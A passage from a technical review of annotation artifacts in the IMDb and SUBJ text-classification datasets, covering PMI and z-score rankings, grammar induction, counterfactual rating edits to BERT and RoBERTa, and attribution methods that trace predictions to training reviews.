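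Smoothing can also reverse the PMI ranking. The ratings still rank higher after adding 100 to each count, with 0.76 bits against 0.62 for the complaints, but the complaints rank higher once 213 or more is added.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a similar difference when they ranked single words. They ranked the words in 5,000 IMDb training reviews by PMI and by the z-score, then counted how many of the top five were numbers from 1 to 10, which probably came from ratings. One of the top five words by PMI was such a number (20%), compared with none by the z-score. This difference is small and depends on the cutoff, since the z-score's top ten did include rating tokens, but its direction is what we would expect from the worked example.

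Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tried methods that examine a fine-tuned BERT model instead of the counts, and the best of these put a number in the top five for 99% of test reviews. But all of those reviews contained a rating, and the counting methods did not use those reviews. They therefore caution against comparing the two results directly.

### Where counts mislead

An n-gram list is so long that many items will seem associated with the label by chance. Wang and Manning's IMDb vocabulary had 392,000 items. If none of them were related to the label, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would still flag almost 4,000. Gardner and colleagues guard against this in SNLI with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested, about 28,000. This raises the z-score threshold from 2.3 to about 5.0. For the much longer IMDb list, the threshold would be only slightly higher,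 at about 5.4.

A corrected threshold also deals with rare n-grams, because the purity it requires depends on *n*. With two labels and a threshold of 5.0, an n-gram that occurs 100 times needs a purity of 75%, and one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. An n-gram that occurs fewer than 25 times can't pass at all. The test is less useful for very common words, which in a large dataset pass with only a slight association. In SNLI, for example, "for" and "to" have the two highest z-scores for the neutral label. An n-gram that passes probably has a real association with the label, but the association may be too small to matter.

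Without such a test, researchers often drop n-grams below some minimum frequency, but a low minimum leaves much of the noise. If a word unrelated to sentiment occurs in five reviews, the chance that all five have the same label is 1 in 16, so about 600 of 10,000 such words would have a purity of 100%. Monroe and colleagues show similar noise in Senate speeches on abortion. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense, but the ratio for "April" was 7.4. They add that a cut-off tends to fill the top of the list with words that only just clear it.

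A more direct safeguard is to check the highest-ranked n-grams on texts that weren't used to rank them. Schuster and colleagues did this with FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence. They ranked bigrams by how strongly they were associated with the label "refutes", and found that all ten of the top bigrams were still associated with it in a separate part of the data. "Did not" had a purity of 83% in the training set and 90% in the second set. This rules out chance, but the association could still result from how the data was collected, because both sets came from the same source.

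N-grams also occur together. "Van", "damme" and "van damme" appear in nearly the same reviews, so listing all three provides hardly more information than listing one. Adding up their mutual information would count nearly the same information three times. A word may also score well only because it occurs with other words that predict the label. If people who complain about a film's length also tend to call it boring, "minutes" will be associated with negative reviews even if length itself is unrelated to quality.

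The signal can also be spread across so many n-grams that the highest-ranked ones account for little of it. In the fake-news dataset that Verma audited, removing the 1,000 words with the largest weights lowered a linear classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) only from 0.98 to 0.93. The classes came from different publishers, whose house styles differed in so many small ways that no short list of words could capture them. The two classes in SUBJ also come from different sources, so a similar result there would not be surprising.

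Some cues are not n-grams. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that the length of the second sentence predicts the label, and that neutral sentences tend to be long. The formulas work for any feature that a text either has or lacks, so a researcher who thinks of length can test it, but a list of n-grams will not reveal it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of programs that detect malicious prompts, applies mutual information to features extracted from a language model's internal activity, scoring each as active or inactive. This can find patterns that no word list contains, but someone then has to work out what each feature represents.

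Counting can't show that a model uses a cue. To test this, Gardner and colleagues gave models single-word inputs. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label with the 50 lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the high-scoring words. With RoBERTa on a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. This is evidence that models learn some of these correlations, including ones too weak to stand out when ranked by PMI. But Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the same words differently in context.

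### Grouping variants with a grammar

Reviewers can express the same pattern in many ways. One might write "8/10", another "8 out of 10" or "my vote is eight", and a list of n-grams includes each version separately. Each may be too rare to rank high, even if the pattern as a whole is common. A researcher who already suspects that ratings predict the label can write a search rule that covers all the versions, but a method for discovering cues should not depend on knowing them in advance. Friedman and colleagues therefore used a technique called grammar induction, in which a program learns which phrases belong together.

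A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building sentences. Some rules replace a symbol with two other symbols, and others replace a symbol with a word. In a probabilistic grammar, each rule has a probability. For instance, a symbol R might expand into F and T, F into N and S, N into "8", S into "/" and T into "10". If those five rules have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, R produces "8/10" in this way with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0018. Replacing the rule for "8" with one for "7" produces "7/10" from the same symbol. A parse tree shows which symbol expanded into what. The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all the trees that can produce it.

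Grammar induction works backwards from sentences to rules. The program starts with a fixed number of symbols that have no meaning, and adjusts the rule probabilities to make the training sentences as probable as possible. Attempts to do this directly had a long record of failure. Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019), in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, got better results by having a small neural network compute the probabilities from a list of numbers for each symbol, so that related rules could share information. Friedman and colleagues adopted the simpler of their two designs. Their procedure for IMDb and SUBJ was as follows:

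1. Train a grammar with 96 symbols and a vocabulary of up to 20,000 words on the sentences, without their labels.
2. Find the most probable parse tree for each sentence.
3. Collect every complete subtree, meaning a symbol together with everything below it down to the words.
4. Compute the mutual information between each subtree's presence and the label.
5. Take the highest-scoring subtrees and merge those that have the same symbol at the root and the same majority label.

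A merged group counts as present if a text contains any of its subtrees, as in the worked example. For IMDb, the grammar was trained on separate sentences, but groups are counted over whole reviews. Splitting the reviews into sentences saves a lot of computation because parsing time grows with the cube of the length, so a sentence twice as long takes about eight times as long to parse.

Phrases are grouped under one symbol because they have similar structure and appear in similar places. Both labels share one grammar, so a symbol means the same thing in positive and negative reviews. In IMDb, symbol 29 produced "4/10", "10 out of 10", "my grade: D" and "my vote is eight", although the program had no rule for finding ratings. The labels are used only at the end, when the merging step separates the high ratings from the low ones.

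The grouping is imperfect. "Highly recommended" shares a group with the high ratings, and fragments such as "8/" form another group under symbol 16, presumably because the grammar builds "8/" first and then attaches the "10". The purity figures are also probably slightly too high, because the program selects subtrees that are strongly associated with a label, merges those associated with the same label, and then measures purity on the same reviews. Checking the groups on held-out reviews, as Schuster and colleagues did with their bigrams, would remove that bias.

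Friedman and colleagues compared the grammar with plain n-grams on SNLI, using a version of the grammar that parses both sentences of a pair together. In one of its groups, the subject changes to an opposite, such as from "man" to "woman", and 91% of the pairs are labeled "contradiction". Requiring only that "man" appear anywhere in the first sentence and "woman" in the second, and likewise for the other opposites, lowers the purity to 66%. Looking at the second sentence alone lowers it to 36%, barely above the one third expected by chance.

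The grammar's groups were also better at picking out BERT's mistakes. BERT correctly classified 62% of the counter-examples to the grammar's version of this cue, compared with 81% for the looser word pairs. But on a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, the grammar and the word pairs gave similar results. Friedman and colleagues did not run this comparison on IMDb or SUBJ, where the grammar's main benefit is collecting variants.

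### How far word counts go

The log-count ratio serves directly as a set of weights, so researchers can use it to measure how much of a benchmark's score n-grams can provide. Wang and Manning tested it on both datasets in 2012, along with a support vector machine (SVM). They also introduced a hybrid, NBSVM, which multiplies each n-gram's presence by its log-count ratio before training the SVM. It pulls the trained weights towards their average size, which keeps them closer to naive Bayes. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labeled correctly.

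| Classifier | IMDb, unigrams | IMDb, with bigrams | SUBJ, unigrams | SUBJ, with bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 83.55 | 86.59 | 92.58 | 93.56 |
| SVM | 86.95 | 89.16 | 90.84 | 91.74 |
| NBSVM | 88.29 | 91.22 | 92.40 | 93.18 |

Bigrams added two to three points on IMDb and slightly less than one on SUBJ. Wang and Manning estimated that statistical significance required a difference of at least 0.4 points on IMDb and 0.8 on SUBJ, so the gains on IMDb are clear and those on SUBJ are borderline. They attributed the benefit of bigrams to modified words ("not funny" would be an example). Adding trigrams made the results slightly worse.

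These accuracies show that a program can label about nine in ten texts correctly in either dataset without using any word order beyond adjacent pairs. In SUBJ it hardly needs training in the usual sense, since Naive Bayes, whose weights come straight from the counts, scored almost two points higher than the SVM. The accuracies don't measure artifacts, because the classifiers assign weights to "superb", "8/10" and "his wife" alike.

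## What the counts show in IMDb and in the subjectivity dataset

Friedman and colleagues ran their grammar method on the training texts of both datasets. In IMDb, they found that ratings, people's names and lengths of time correlate with the label, although ordinary words of praise and complaint rank higher. In SUBJ, phrases typical of plot summaries and film criticism rank highest.

### Ratings, names and lengths of time in IMDb

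The table lists the six groups of phrases that Friedman and colleagues singled out in IMDb. They built the 48 groups in their appendix from the 1,000 highest-scoring phrases of two or more words, and rank is a group's position among those 48 by mutual information. Coverage assumes 25,000 training reviews.

| Cue | Examples | Reviews | Usual label | Purity | Coverage | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
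| High ratings | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10 | 486 | positive | 98.8% | 1.9% | 19 |
| Low ratings | 4/10, 3/10, 1/10 | 429 | negative | 96.8% | 1.7% | 26 |
| Names in positive reviews | Walter Matthau, Jon Voight, James Stewart, William Powell, Philo Vance | 751 | positive | 88.6% | 3.0% | 25 |
| Names in negative reviews | Ed Wood, Steven Seagal, Uwe Boll, Van Damme, Tom Savini | 174 | negative | 95.5% | 0.7% | 38 |
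| Lengths of time | 90 minutes, 2 hours, 30 minutes, five minutes | 1,412 | negative | 76.7% | 5.6% | 27 |
| "Many years" | many years | 95 | positive | 69.1% | 0.4% | 47 |

These purities are calculated with a smoothing constant of 1, so 481 positive reviews out of 486 give 98.8% rather than the 99.0% in the earlier example.

Reviewers write ratings in several notations, including letter grades and stars. Friedman and colleagues counted some of the variants separately:

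| Notation | Reviews | Usual label | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 out of 10", "4 out of 10", "1 out of 10" | 41 | negative | 100% |
| "my grade: D", "my grade: F", "my grade: C" | 33 | negative | 100% |
| "1/2 from", then four asterisks | 44 | negative | 93.2% |
| "10 out of 10", "7 out of 10", "8 out of 10" | 51 | positive | 100% |
| "my vote is eight", "my vote is seven" | 40 | positive | 100% |

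Only the star notation has counter-examples, as three of its 44 reviews are positive. The phrase leaves out any stars before the fraction, so it matches both one and a half stars out of four and three and a half, which probably explains the three positive reviews. In the larger groups, 13 positive reviews contain a low rating and 5 negative reviews contain a phrase from the high-rating group. A reviewer might be quoting someone else's score or rating the special effects separately. A disappointed viewer may also write that a film came "highly recommended", which counts towards the high-rating group.

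More reviewers probably typed a rating than these rows show. The appendix also groups fragments such as "3/" and "4/" (2,123 reviews, 79% negative) and "8/" and "9/" (1,700 reviews, 77% positive). Some of these probably come from fractions or dates, such as "2 1/2 hours" or "9/11", which would explain their lower purity. The fragments occur in at most 3,823 reviews, or 15% of the training set, compared with at most 915, or 3.7%, for complete ratings.

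The lengths of time appear in 1,083 negative reviews and 329 positive ones. Friedman and colleagues describe them as mentions of how long the film is, but few films last five or ten minutes. Such phrases better fit complaints like "I switched it off after 10 minutes", so part of this group may express sentiment. "Many years" is more common in positive reviews, perhaps because people write "the best comedy in many years". However, its z-score is only 3.8, below the threshold of about 5.4 that a correction for the length of the IMDb list would require, so the association could be a coincidence.

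### Why a name predicts a label

Friedman and colleagues loosely call the two groups of names "negative actors" and "positive actors". Seagal and Van Damme are action stars, but Ed Wood and Uwe Boll are known as directors, Wood for *Plan 9 from Outer Space* and Boll for films based on video games. Tom Savini is best known for make-up effects, though he also acts and directs. Philo Vance is a fictional detective whom William Powell played in several films around 1930, so the two names probably occur in many of the same reviews.

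When nearly everyone dislikes a director's films, the director's name predicts the negative label, even if one film was better received. Suppose a director has six films in the training set, and 20 reviews of each mention the director's name. If 90% of those reviews are negative for five of the films and 30% are negative for the sixth, then 96 of the 120 reviews are negative, and the name has a purity of 80%. The purity would be the same even if every mention were as neutral as "directed by".

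IMDb includes at most 30 reviews per film, so the 174 reviews in the negative group must cover at least six films, and the 751 in the positive group at least 26. Neither group of names therefore depends on one or two notorious titles, though a single name could still depend on very few films. The purity of "Uwe Boll" alone can't be worked out from these counts, because they cover whole groups, which may contain more names than the five that Friedman and colleagues print.

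Comparisons also affect the counts. A reviewer who writes that a thriller makes Ed Wood look talented adds a negative review to Wood's count. *Ed Wood* is also the title of Tim Burton's well-liked 1994 film about the director, but the negative group has only seven positive reviews, so the training set probably contains few or no reviews of that film. Thirty such reviews, 27 of them positive, would have lowered the group's purity from 96% to about 83%, or moved "Ed Wood" to the positive group. A name's purity can therefore depend on which films happen to be in the training half.

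The positive names may also reflect another kind of selection. Stewart and Powell made most of their films decades before IMDb existed. People who review a film from 1940 online often sought it out because of its reputation, while forgettable films from that year go unwatched. Reviews that mention these actors would then be more favourable than their careers as a whole deserve.

A reputation is reasonable evidence of whether a film is good, but weak evidence of what a particular reviewer thought of it. A classifier that treated "Van Damme" as a sign of a negative review would tend to misclassify reviews of *JCVD* (2008), in which Van Damme plays himself and which many critics liked.

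### Ordinary sentiment phrases rank higher

The groups at the top of the IMDb list are mostly praise and complaint. The first begins "so bad, waste your time" and has 7,010 reviews. The next three are "a must see" and "a great movie" (5,660 reviews, 74% positive), "waste of time" and "terrible movie" (2,201 reviews, 87% negative), and "great job" and "wonderful movie" (3,208 reviews, 79% positive). The highest-ranked group made of pieces of ratings is 14th. Ratings and the names in negative reviews have higher purities than any of the top four groups but occur in far fewer reviews.

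Some phrases are hard to classify as either sentiment or artifact. "Horror movie" is in the same group as "bad movie", and "low budget" is in the same group as "boring". Neither "horror movie" nor "low budget" is a complaint in itself, but both are more common in negative reviews. An opening quotation mark before words such as "film", "movie" or "plot" occurs in 226 reviews, 92% of them negative. Reviewers presumably use the quotation marks to suggest that the film or plot hardly deserves the name. This cue expresses the reviewer's attitude, although a program can detect it without understanding the review.

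The counts also give a rough estimate of how much the suspected artifacts could add to a score. A simple rule could use five groups of phrases: high ratings, low ratings, both groups of names, and lengths of time. It would assign a group's usual label to any review containing one of that group's phrases and guess on the rest. If no review contains phrases from two groups, the rule is right on 2,813 of the 3,252 reviews that contain a cue and on half of the others, for an accuracy of 54.7%. The ratings alone give 51.8%. Replacing the complete ratings with the wider groups of fragments raises the five-group accuracy to about 57%.

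By the same method, the "so bad" group reaches 57.8% on its own. Wang and Manning's classifiers scored between 84% and 91% on the test reviews, so most of that performance must come from something other than these five groups. Many weaker cues, such as genre names, could add to the total without ranking high individually.

### Plot summaries and film criticism in SUBJ

In SUBJ, the suspected artifacts rank highest. The first six rows below are the six highest-ranking groups in the appendix, and the other four are selected from further down. Purity again includes the constant of 1.

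| Phrases | Sentences | Usual label | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| his life, his wife, his father, his mother | 1,628 | objective | 80.1% |
| a movie, the film, the movie, this movie | 980 | subjective | 86.3% |
| the movie, but it, the film, if you | 702 | subjective | 88.8% |
| decides to, has been, begins to | 747 | objective | 82.1% |
| best friend, young man | 471 | objective | 89.6% |
| finds himself, finds out, falls in love, is sent | 460 | objective | 87.4% |
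| running time, romantic comedy | 293 | subjective | 94.9% |
| the two, when he, where he, the gang | 250 | objective | 93.3% |
| comes off, makes up, 'd expect | 205 | subjective | 85.5% |
| one day, along the way, in the meantime | 41 | objective | 95.3% |

"The film" appears in two rows because the grammar can produce it from two symbols. The figures for "finds himself" and "comes off" follow the counts by label in the paper's appendix. Their rows appear to be swapped in the main text.

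The objective phrases suit plot summaries. "His wife", "best friend" and "the gang" identify characters, while "decides to", "finds out" and "falls in love" tell what they do, in the present tense. "One day" and "in the meantime" put the events in order. The subjective phrases suit the snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, where critics mention "the film" and its "running time", address the reader with "if you", and compare the film with what "you'd expect".

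None of the phrases printed for the top six groups contains a word of praise or complaint. But the list omits single words, so it cannot show how high "funny" or "dull" would rank.

The cues also cover much more of SUBJ than ratings and names do of IMDb. SUBJ has 10,000 sentences in total, so the group with "his wife" covers at least 16% of the training sentences, and the first group with "the film" covers at least 10%. But critics sometimes retell part of a story, and 323 subjective sentences contain a phrase from the "his wife" group. Plot summaries also sometimes refer to the film itself, as in the objective sentence that starts "the movie begins in the past where a young boy named sam".

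### Asking a language model to describe the two classes

Someone still has to work out what the phrases in a list have in common. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) automated that step. Its two-stage system takes two groups of texts and returns short descriptions that are true of one group more often than the other.

The first stage proposes descriptions using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned for this purpose. The model receives five texts from each group and completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Because five texts could easily be untypical, the researchers first trained a RoBERTa classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then sampled from the 5% of texts it classified most confidently, the top 20%, and all the texts. Ten samples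 at each level, with two completions per sample, gave 60 candidate descriptions.

The second stage checks the candidates on more texts. A question-answering model receives one text from each group, *x*₁ and *x*₀, and has to say whether *x*₁ fits the description *s* better than *x*₀ does. The program then swaps the texts and asks again, in case the model tends to say yes regardless of the order. If *V* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score for the pair is

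½ [ *V*(*s*, *x*₁, *x*₀) − *V*(*s*, *x*₀, *x*₁) + 1 ]

The score is 1 if the description fits only *x*₁ better, 0 if it fits only *x*₀ better, and ½ if the model gives the same answer both times. The program averages the score over 400 random pairs and keeps the five best descriptions.

The system returned "is a plot summary of a film" for the objective class of SUBJ and "is a quote from a film review" for the subjective class. Zhong and colleagues then reread Pang and Lee's paper, found the passage about Rotten Tomatoes and IMDb, and concluded that these descriptions were more accurate than the usual ones.

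The researchers had counted the SUBJ results as failures in their own evaluation. For each of 54 classification tasks, they graded how closely the system's best description matched descriptions written by people. The meaning was the same or close in 41 tasks, and the description was unrelated in six, including the two SUBJ classes. The human descriptions were "contains subjective opinions" and "is a more objective description of what happened", so the system's "is a review of a movie" and "is a plot summary of a film" got the lowest grade.

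Fine-tuned language models can produce plausible but wrong descriptions, and the model that checks them also makes mistakes. Two other kinds of evidence support this result. Pang and Lee documented their sources, and the grammar method, which doesn't use this kind of language model, points to the same difference. Zhong and colleagues leave dataset users to decide whether being "review like" is a good enough approximation to subjectivity.

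### SUBJ as a general test of subjectivity

Zhong and colleagues name four papers that used SUBJ to test subjectivity classification with few labelled examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot), and write that the researchers behind them were unaware of how the dataset was made. Two members of Zhong's team had co-written one of the four, *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* (Zhong, Lee and colleagues, 2021). For that paper, the researchers turned 43 datasets into yes-or-no questions and trained a model on some of them to see whether it could answer the others. Their question for SUBJ was "Is the text objective?" They looked at a few examples from each dataset, and a second author proofread every question. They still missed the problem, perhaps because a small sample of SUBJ looks like a mix of opinions and facts. Their example of a subjective sentence calls a film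 "a small gem".

*FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark for few-shot learning, with SUBJ as one of three tasks used only for testing. Some of the benchmark's tests provide no labelled examples, so the model has to rely on the wording of the labels.

The other two papers report accuracies on SUBJ. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, added "This is" and a blank after each sentence, and compared the probabilities that RoBERTa-large gave to "subjective" and "objective" as the missing word. Without training examples, this method was right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 90.8% with 32 labelled sentences and to 97.0% with the full training set. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, found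 a similar gap with GPT-2 Large. Its average accuracy was between 51% and 58% without examples, depending on the method, and 86.3% after they trained only the output layer on 16 examples.

We would expect this gap if the words "subjective" and "objective" describe the classes badly, while a few examples are enough to show the difference between reviews and summaries. Min and colleagues suggest another explanation, that judging subjectivity is too unlike predicting text, so the model benefits from having its weights adjusted. Gao and colleagues also saw accuracy rise from 32.0% to 88.8% on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type of answer. The TREC labels do describe the questions, so a poor score without examples doesn't by itself show that a dataset's labels are misleading.

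The source of the labels matters most when a model has no examples. A model given 32 labelled sentences can learn whatever distinction the data contain, and its score is still a fair measure of how fast it learns. A model that has only the label words should try to tell opinion from fact, but its correct answer counts as an error whenever a critic's snippet states a fact or a plot summary includes an opinion.

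Researchers still used SUBJ as a subjectivity test in 2025 and 2026, often to compare prompting methods, which give a model written instructions instead of training it. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (2026) lists SUBJ under "sentiment and subjectivity classification" and tests eight language models on it, with five labelled examples in each prompt. The prompt in *PIAST* (2025) describes a "Subjectivity Classification task", although its examples are about films, such as "The soundtrack was moving." One prompt in *CAPO* (2025), which scored 75.4%, distinguishes factual information from personal opinions, emotions or biases.

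*MO-CAPO* (2026) searches automatically for prompts that are both accurate and cheap to run. Its most accurate prompt for SUBJ scored 89.0% with Mistral-3.2-24B. The prompt's instruction contrasts "verifiable information" with personal feelings, beliefs or interpretations, and three labelled examples follow. The first, labelled "objective", is about a man who takes lessons from "sharonna whom he begins to fall for". Whether a character is falling in love is hardly verifiable information and may well take some interpretation to decide, so the label makes sense only because the sentence comes from a plot summary.

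Wang and Manning's Naive Bayes classifier scored higher in 2012, at 93.56%, but it could learn how summaries differ from reviews using thousands of training sentences. The Mistral model had three examples and an instruction that described a slightly different distinction. The prompt in *TATRA* (2026) matches the data more closely, defining subjective sentences as "opinions about the movie" and objective ones as "factual plot/story descriptions". Testing one model on the same sentences with each kind of instruction would show how much the definition affects the score.

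Newer tests can avoid the problem by taking both classes from news articles, as the MPQA corpus does. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes an entry in a competition that does this, with a training set of 298 subjective and 523 objective sentences. An example of a subjective sentence is "Gone are the days when they led the world in recession-busting", and an example of an objective one is "The trend is expected to reverse as soon as next month".

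## Experiments that change or delete the rating in a review

Ratings typed into IMDb reviews nearly always agree with the label. Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on them by editing only the rating and checking whether the prediction changes. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, noticed that such edits can change predictions while they were building a general tool for explaining them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then measured this effect on reviews that all contain a rating.

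### Searching for the smallest edit that flips a prediction

MICE explains a classifier's prediction by finding a small change to the text that reverses the prediction. Ross and colleagues took the idea from research suggesting that people usually explain why an event happened instead of a particular alternative. If a classifier labels a review positive, the alternative is "negative", and the explanation is the change to the review that switches the label.

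The method uses two models. The predictor is the classifier under study, a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on IMDb, with a test accuracy of 95.9%. The editor is a version of T5, a Google language model pretrained to fill gaps in text. The first three steps below train the editor, and the rest use it to explain a prediction. The predictor stays the same throughout.

1. For each word in a training review, compute the gradient, which measures how sensitive the predictor's output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word.
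2. Blank out between 20% and 55% of the words, choosing those with the largest gradients.
3. Put the review's label in front of the remaining text and train the editor to restore the missing words.
4. Take a new review, blank out its most influential words, and give the editor the opposite label.
5. Sample 15 ways of filling the gaps and run the predictor on each result.
6. Try four different amounts of blanking, using a binary search between 0% and 55% to find a small amount that is still enough to flip the prediction.
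7. If nothing flips it, keep the three most promising versions and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

The label in step 3 matters because the editor learns from it to choose words that suit a given sentiment. The average edit changed 37% of a review's words when neither stage used labels, and 17% when both did. Ross and colleagues measured this as the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to produce the edit, divided by the length of the original review.

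MICE flipped the prediction on all 5,000 test reviews in the experiment. The experiment covered only a fifth of the test set because each edit took about 15 seconds.

One of these reviews is about a film set in the Second World War. The reviewer is impressed by the depth of the characters, calls the acting "outstanding" and the film "fun", and ends with "7/10". MICE changed only the rating, about one word in a hundred, from "7/10" to "4/10", and the prediction went from positive to negative.

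### Ratings in the 902 smallest edits

To check whether this was an isolated case, Ross and colleagues looked at the edits that changed no more than 5% of a review, which is about 11 words for a review of average length. There were 902 such edits, or 18% of the total.

They then divided each word's share of the removed words by its share of the words in the original reviews. A word that made up 1% of the removals but 0.01% of the original text would have a ratio of 100. They did the same for insertions, and left out words that occurred fewer than ten times. The table shows the five words with the highest ratios in each group.

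| Direction of the edit | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the 20 entries are ratings or numbers that probably belong to ratings. Edits towards "positive" remove low numbers and insert a high one, and edits towards "negative" do the reverse.

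Ross and colleagues chose the smallest edits because these make simple artifacts easier to find. If a single number decides the prediction, changing it is enough, and the edit easily falls under the 5% limit. If a reviewer makes a dozen separate complaints, the editor may have to rewrite most of them, which would put the edit over the limit. The 902 edits therefore overrepresent reviews in which a few words decide the prediction. The table is good evidence that the predictor uses ratings, but it can't show how often a rating decides the prediction across all reviews. A high ratio also doesn't mean that many edits changed a rating, because it measures frequency relative to the original text.

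The editor may also have added to the pattern by inserting ratings, since it learned from labelled IMDb reviews and could itself have picked up the association between "4/10" and the negative label. MICE also doesn't guarantee that every change in an edit was necessary. If an edit replaces a rating and three adjectives, the adjectives alone might have been enough to change the prediction. The war film review avoids this problem because only the rating changed.

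Ross and colleagues suggest that when a review contains a rating, the predictor may use only the rating and ignore the rest of the review. Testing this requires a sample of reviews with ratings, whether or not a small edit can flip the predicted label.

### Deleting the rating and reversing it

Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDb reviews, with another 2,000 for validation, and reached an accuracy of 93.2%. They tested it on 100 reviews that all contained a rating. They edited the ratings in three ways and counted how many predictions flipped.

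| Edit | What happens to "8/10" | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rating | it disappears | 9% |
| Replace the rating with 10 minus the rating | 2/10 | 34% |
| Replace the rating with the opposite extreme | 1/10 | 38% |

The probability that the model gave to its original answer also fell, so the flips don't capture the whole effect.

BERT gave the same answer for 91 of the 100 reviews when the rating was deleted, but changed its answer for 34 when the rating was edited to contradict the prose. So for at least 25 of those 34, the prose alone was enough for BERT to give its original answer, but a contradictory rating outweighed it.

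Both results can hold if a model gives the rating a lot of weight but seldom needs it. Suppose the prose of a review adds 2 points towards "positive" and its rating adds 3, for a total of 5. Deleting the rating leaves 2, which is still positive. Reversing it changes the 3 to −3 and the total to −1, which is negative. BERT doesn't add up evidence this simply.

Subtracting the rating from 10 doesn't always produce a clear reversal. A 4 becomes a 6, which is one of the two scores the labelled IMDb data exclude, and a 10 becomes a 0, which isn't on the scale. These weaker or unfamiliar numbers may be why replacing the rating with the opposite extreme flipped the predictions for four more reviews, but that difference is too small to explain with confidence.

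Some predictions might flip whichever word is deleted, so deleting a neutral word would be a useful comparison. Pezeshkpour and colleagues made this kind of comparison for hate speech detection in tweets, where hiding a random word flipped 1.8% of predictions on average. A single word should matter even less in a review, which is much longer than a tweet. The 9% is therefore probably more than background noise, but it represents only nine reviews, and its standard 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 16%.

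### Whether a review with a contradictory rating has a correct label

It isn't clear how a classifier should label a review that praises a film throughout and ends with "4/10". A reader might suspect a typing error or decide that the reviewer is a harsh marker. The IMDb dataset labels a review negative if the user gave the film a 4, regardless of the text, so a classifier that switches to "negative" gives the same label the dataset would have given.

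This objection applies to both edits that replace the rating and to the war film review, so we can't simply count those flips as errors.

Some reviewers give scores that don't match what they write. *Fault of Our Stars* (2026) found that the rating and the text disagreed in 18.6% of a collection of visitor reviews. The two main patterns were "Conservative Rater" and "Obligatory 5-Star". According to the paper, a rating reflects an overall judgement while the text gives details of the visit, so neither has to be wrong. The rate could be quite different in IMDb, since its reviews are about films and the labelled ones leave out middling scores. But the finding suggests that mismatches between score and text also occur in reviews that researchers haven't edited.

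Deleting the rating mostly avoids the objection. It removes evidence without adding any for the opposite label, and the reviewer's opinion of the film doesn't change, so the original label should still apply. The exception is a review that mixes praise and criticism so that only the rating reveals the verdict. Without the rating, a person might not be able to choose a label either. Some of the nine flips could come from reviews of this kind.

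Even for the replacement edits, the objection affects only the claim that the model fails. If a prediction changes when only the rating has changed, the model is using the rating, whichever label is correct. Researchers could judge whether BERT gives the number too much weight by comparing its predictions with people's labels for the same edited reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

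### Tracing a prediction back to words in training reviews

These edits test a cue that someone already suspects. Pezeshkpour and colleagues mainly wanted to help researchers find cues they didn't know about, and tested their method on ratings as a known case. The method combines two existing ways of explaining a prediction. Feature attribution scores the words in the test review by how much they matter to the prediction. Instance attribution scores the training reviews by how much they influenced the prediction, but the researcher still has to read them and work out why.

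**Training-feature attribution** scores the words inside the influential training reviews. For each test review, the basic version works as follows:

1. Rank the training reviews by their influence on the prediction.
2. Take the top 10% and the bottom 10%.
3. In each of these reviews, find the word that contributes most to its influence.
4. List the five words that come up most often.

Another version replaces the last two steps with a bag-of-words classifier trained to distinguish the most influential reviews from the least influential, then lists the words with the largest weights.

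Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked training reviews by similarity and by relative influence. Similarity, as we call it here, measures how close a training review is to the test review in BERT's internal representation. Relative influence estimates how the prediction would change if the training review counted for more. They scored words with either plain gradients, as in MICE, or integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual text.

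A method counted as successful on a review if the five listed words included a number from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of the 100 test reviews on which each method succeeded.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice of words | 1.7% |
| Plain gradients on the test review | 64% |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78% |
| Relative influence, with all words in a review counted equally | 0% |
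| Similarity with plain gradients | 84% |
| Similarity with integrated gradients | 53% |
| Similarity with the bag-of-words classifier | 99% |
| Relative influence with plain gradients | 98% |
| Relative influence with integrated gradients | 78% |
| Relative influence with the bag-of-words classifier | 48% |

The best combinations of training-feature attribution clearly beat plain attribution, but two of the six did worse than either kind of gradient on the test review. The bag-of-words classifier gave both the best and the worst result, depending on how the training reviews were ranked. Someone looking for an unknown artifact wouldn't know in advance which combination to trust. They would also need test texts that contain the artifact, as all 100 did here. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach.

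A high success rate doesn't mean that the rating decided the prediction, because a model can be sensitive to a word that it doesn't need. Plain gradients listed a number for 64% of the reviews, but deleting the rating flipped the prediction for only 9%.

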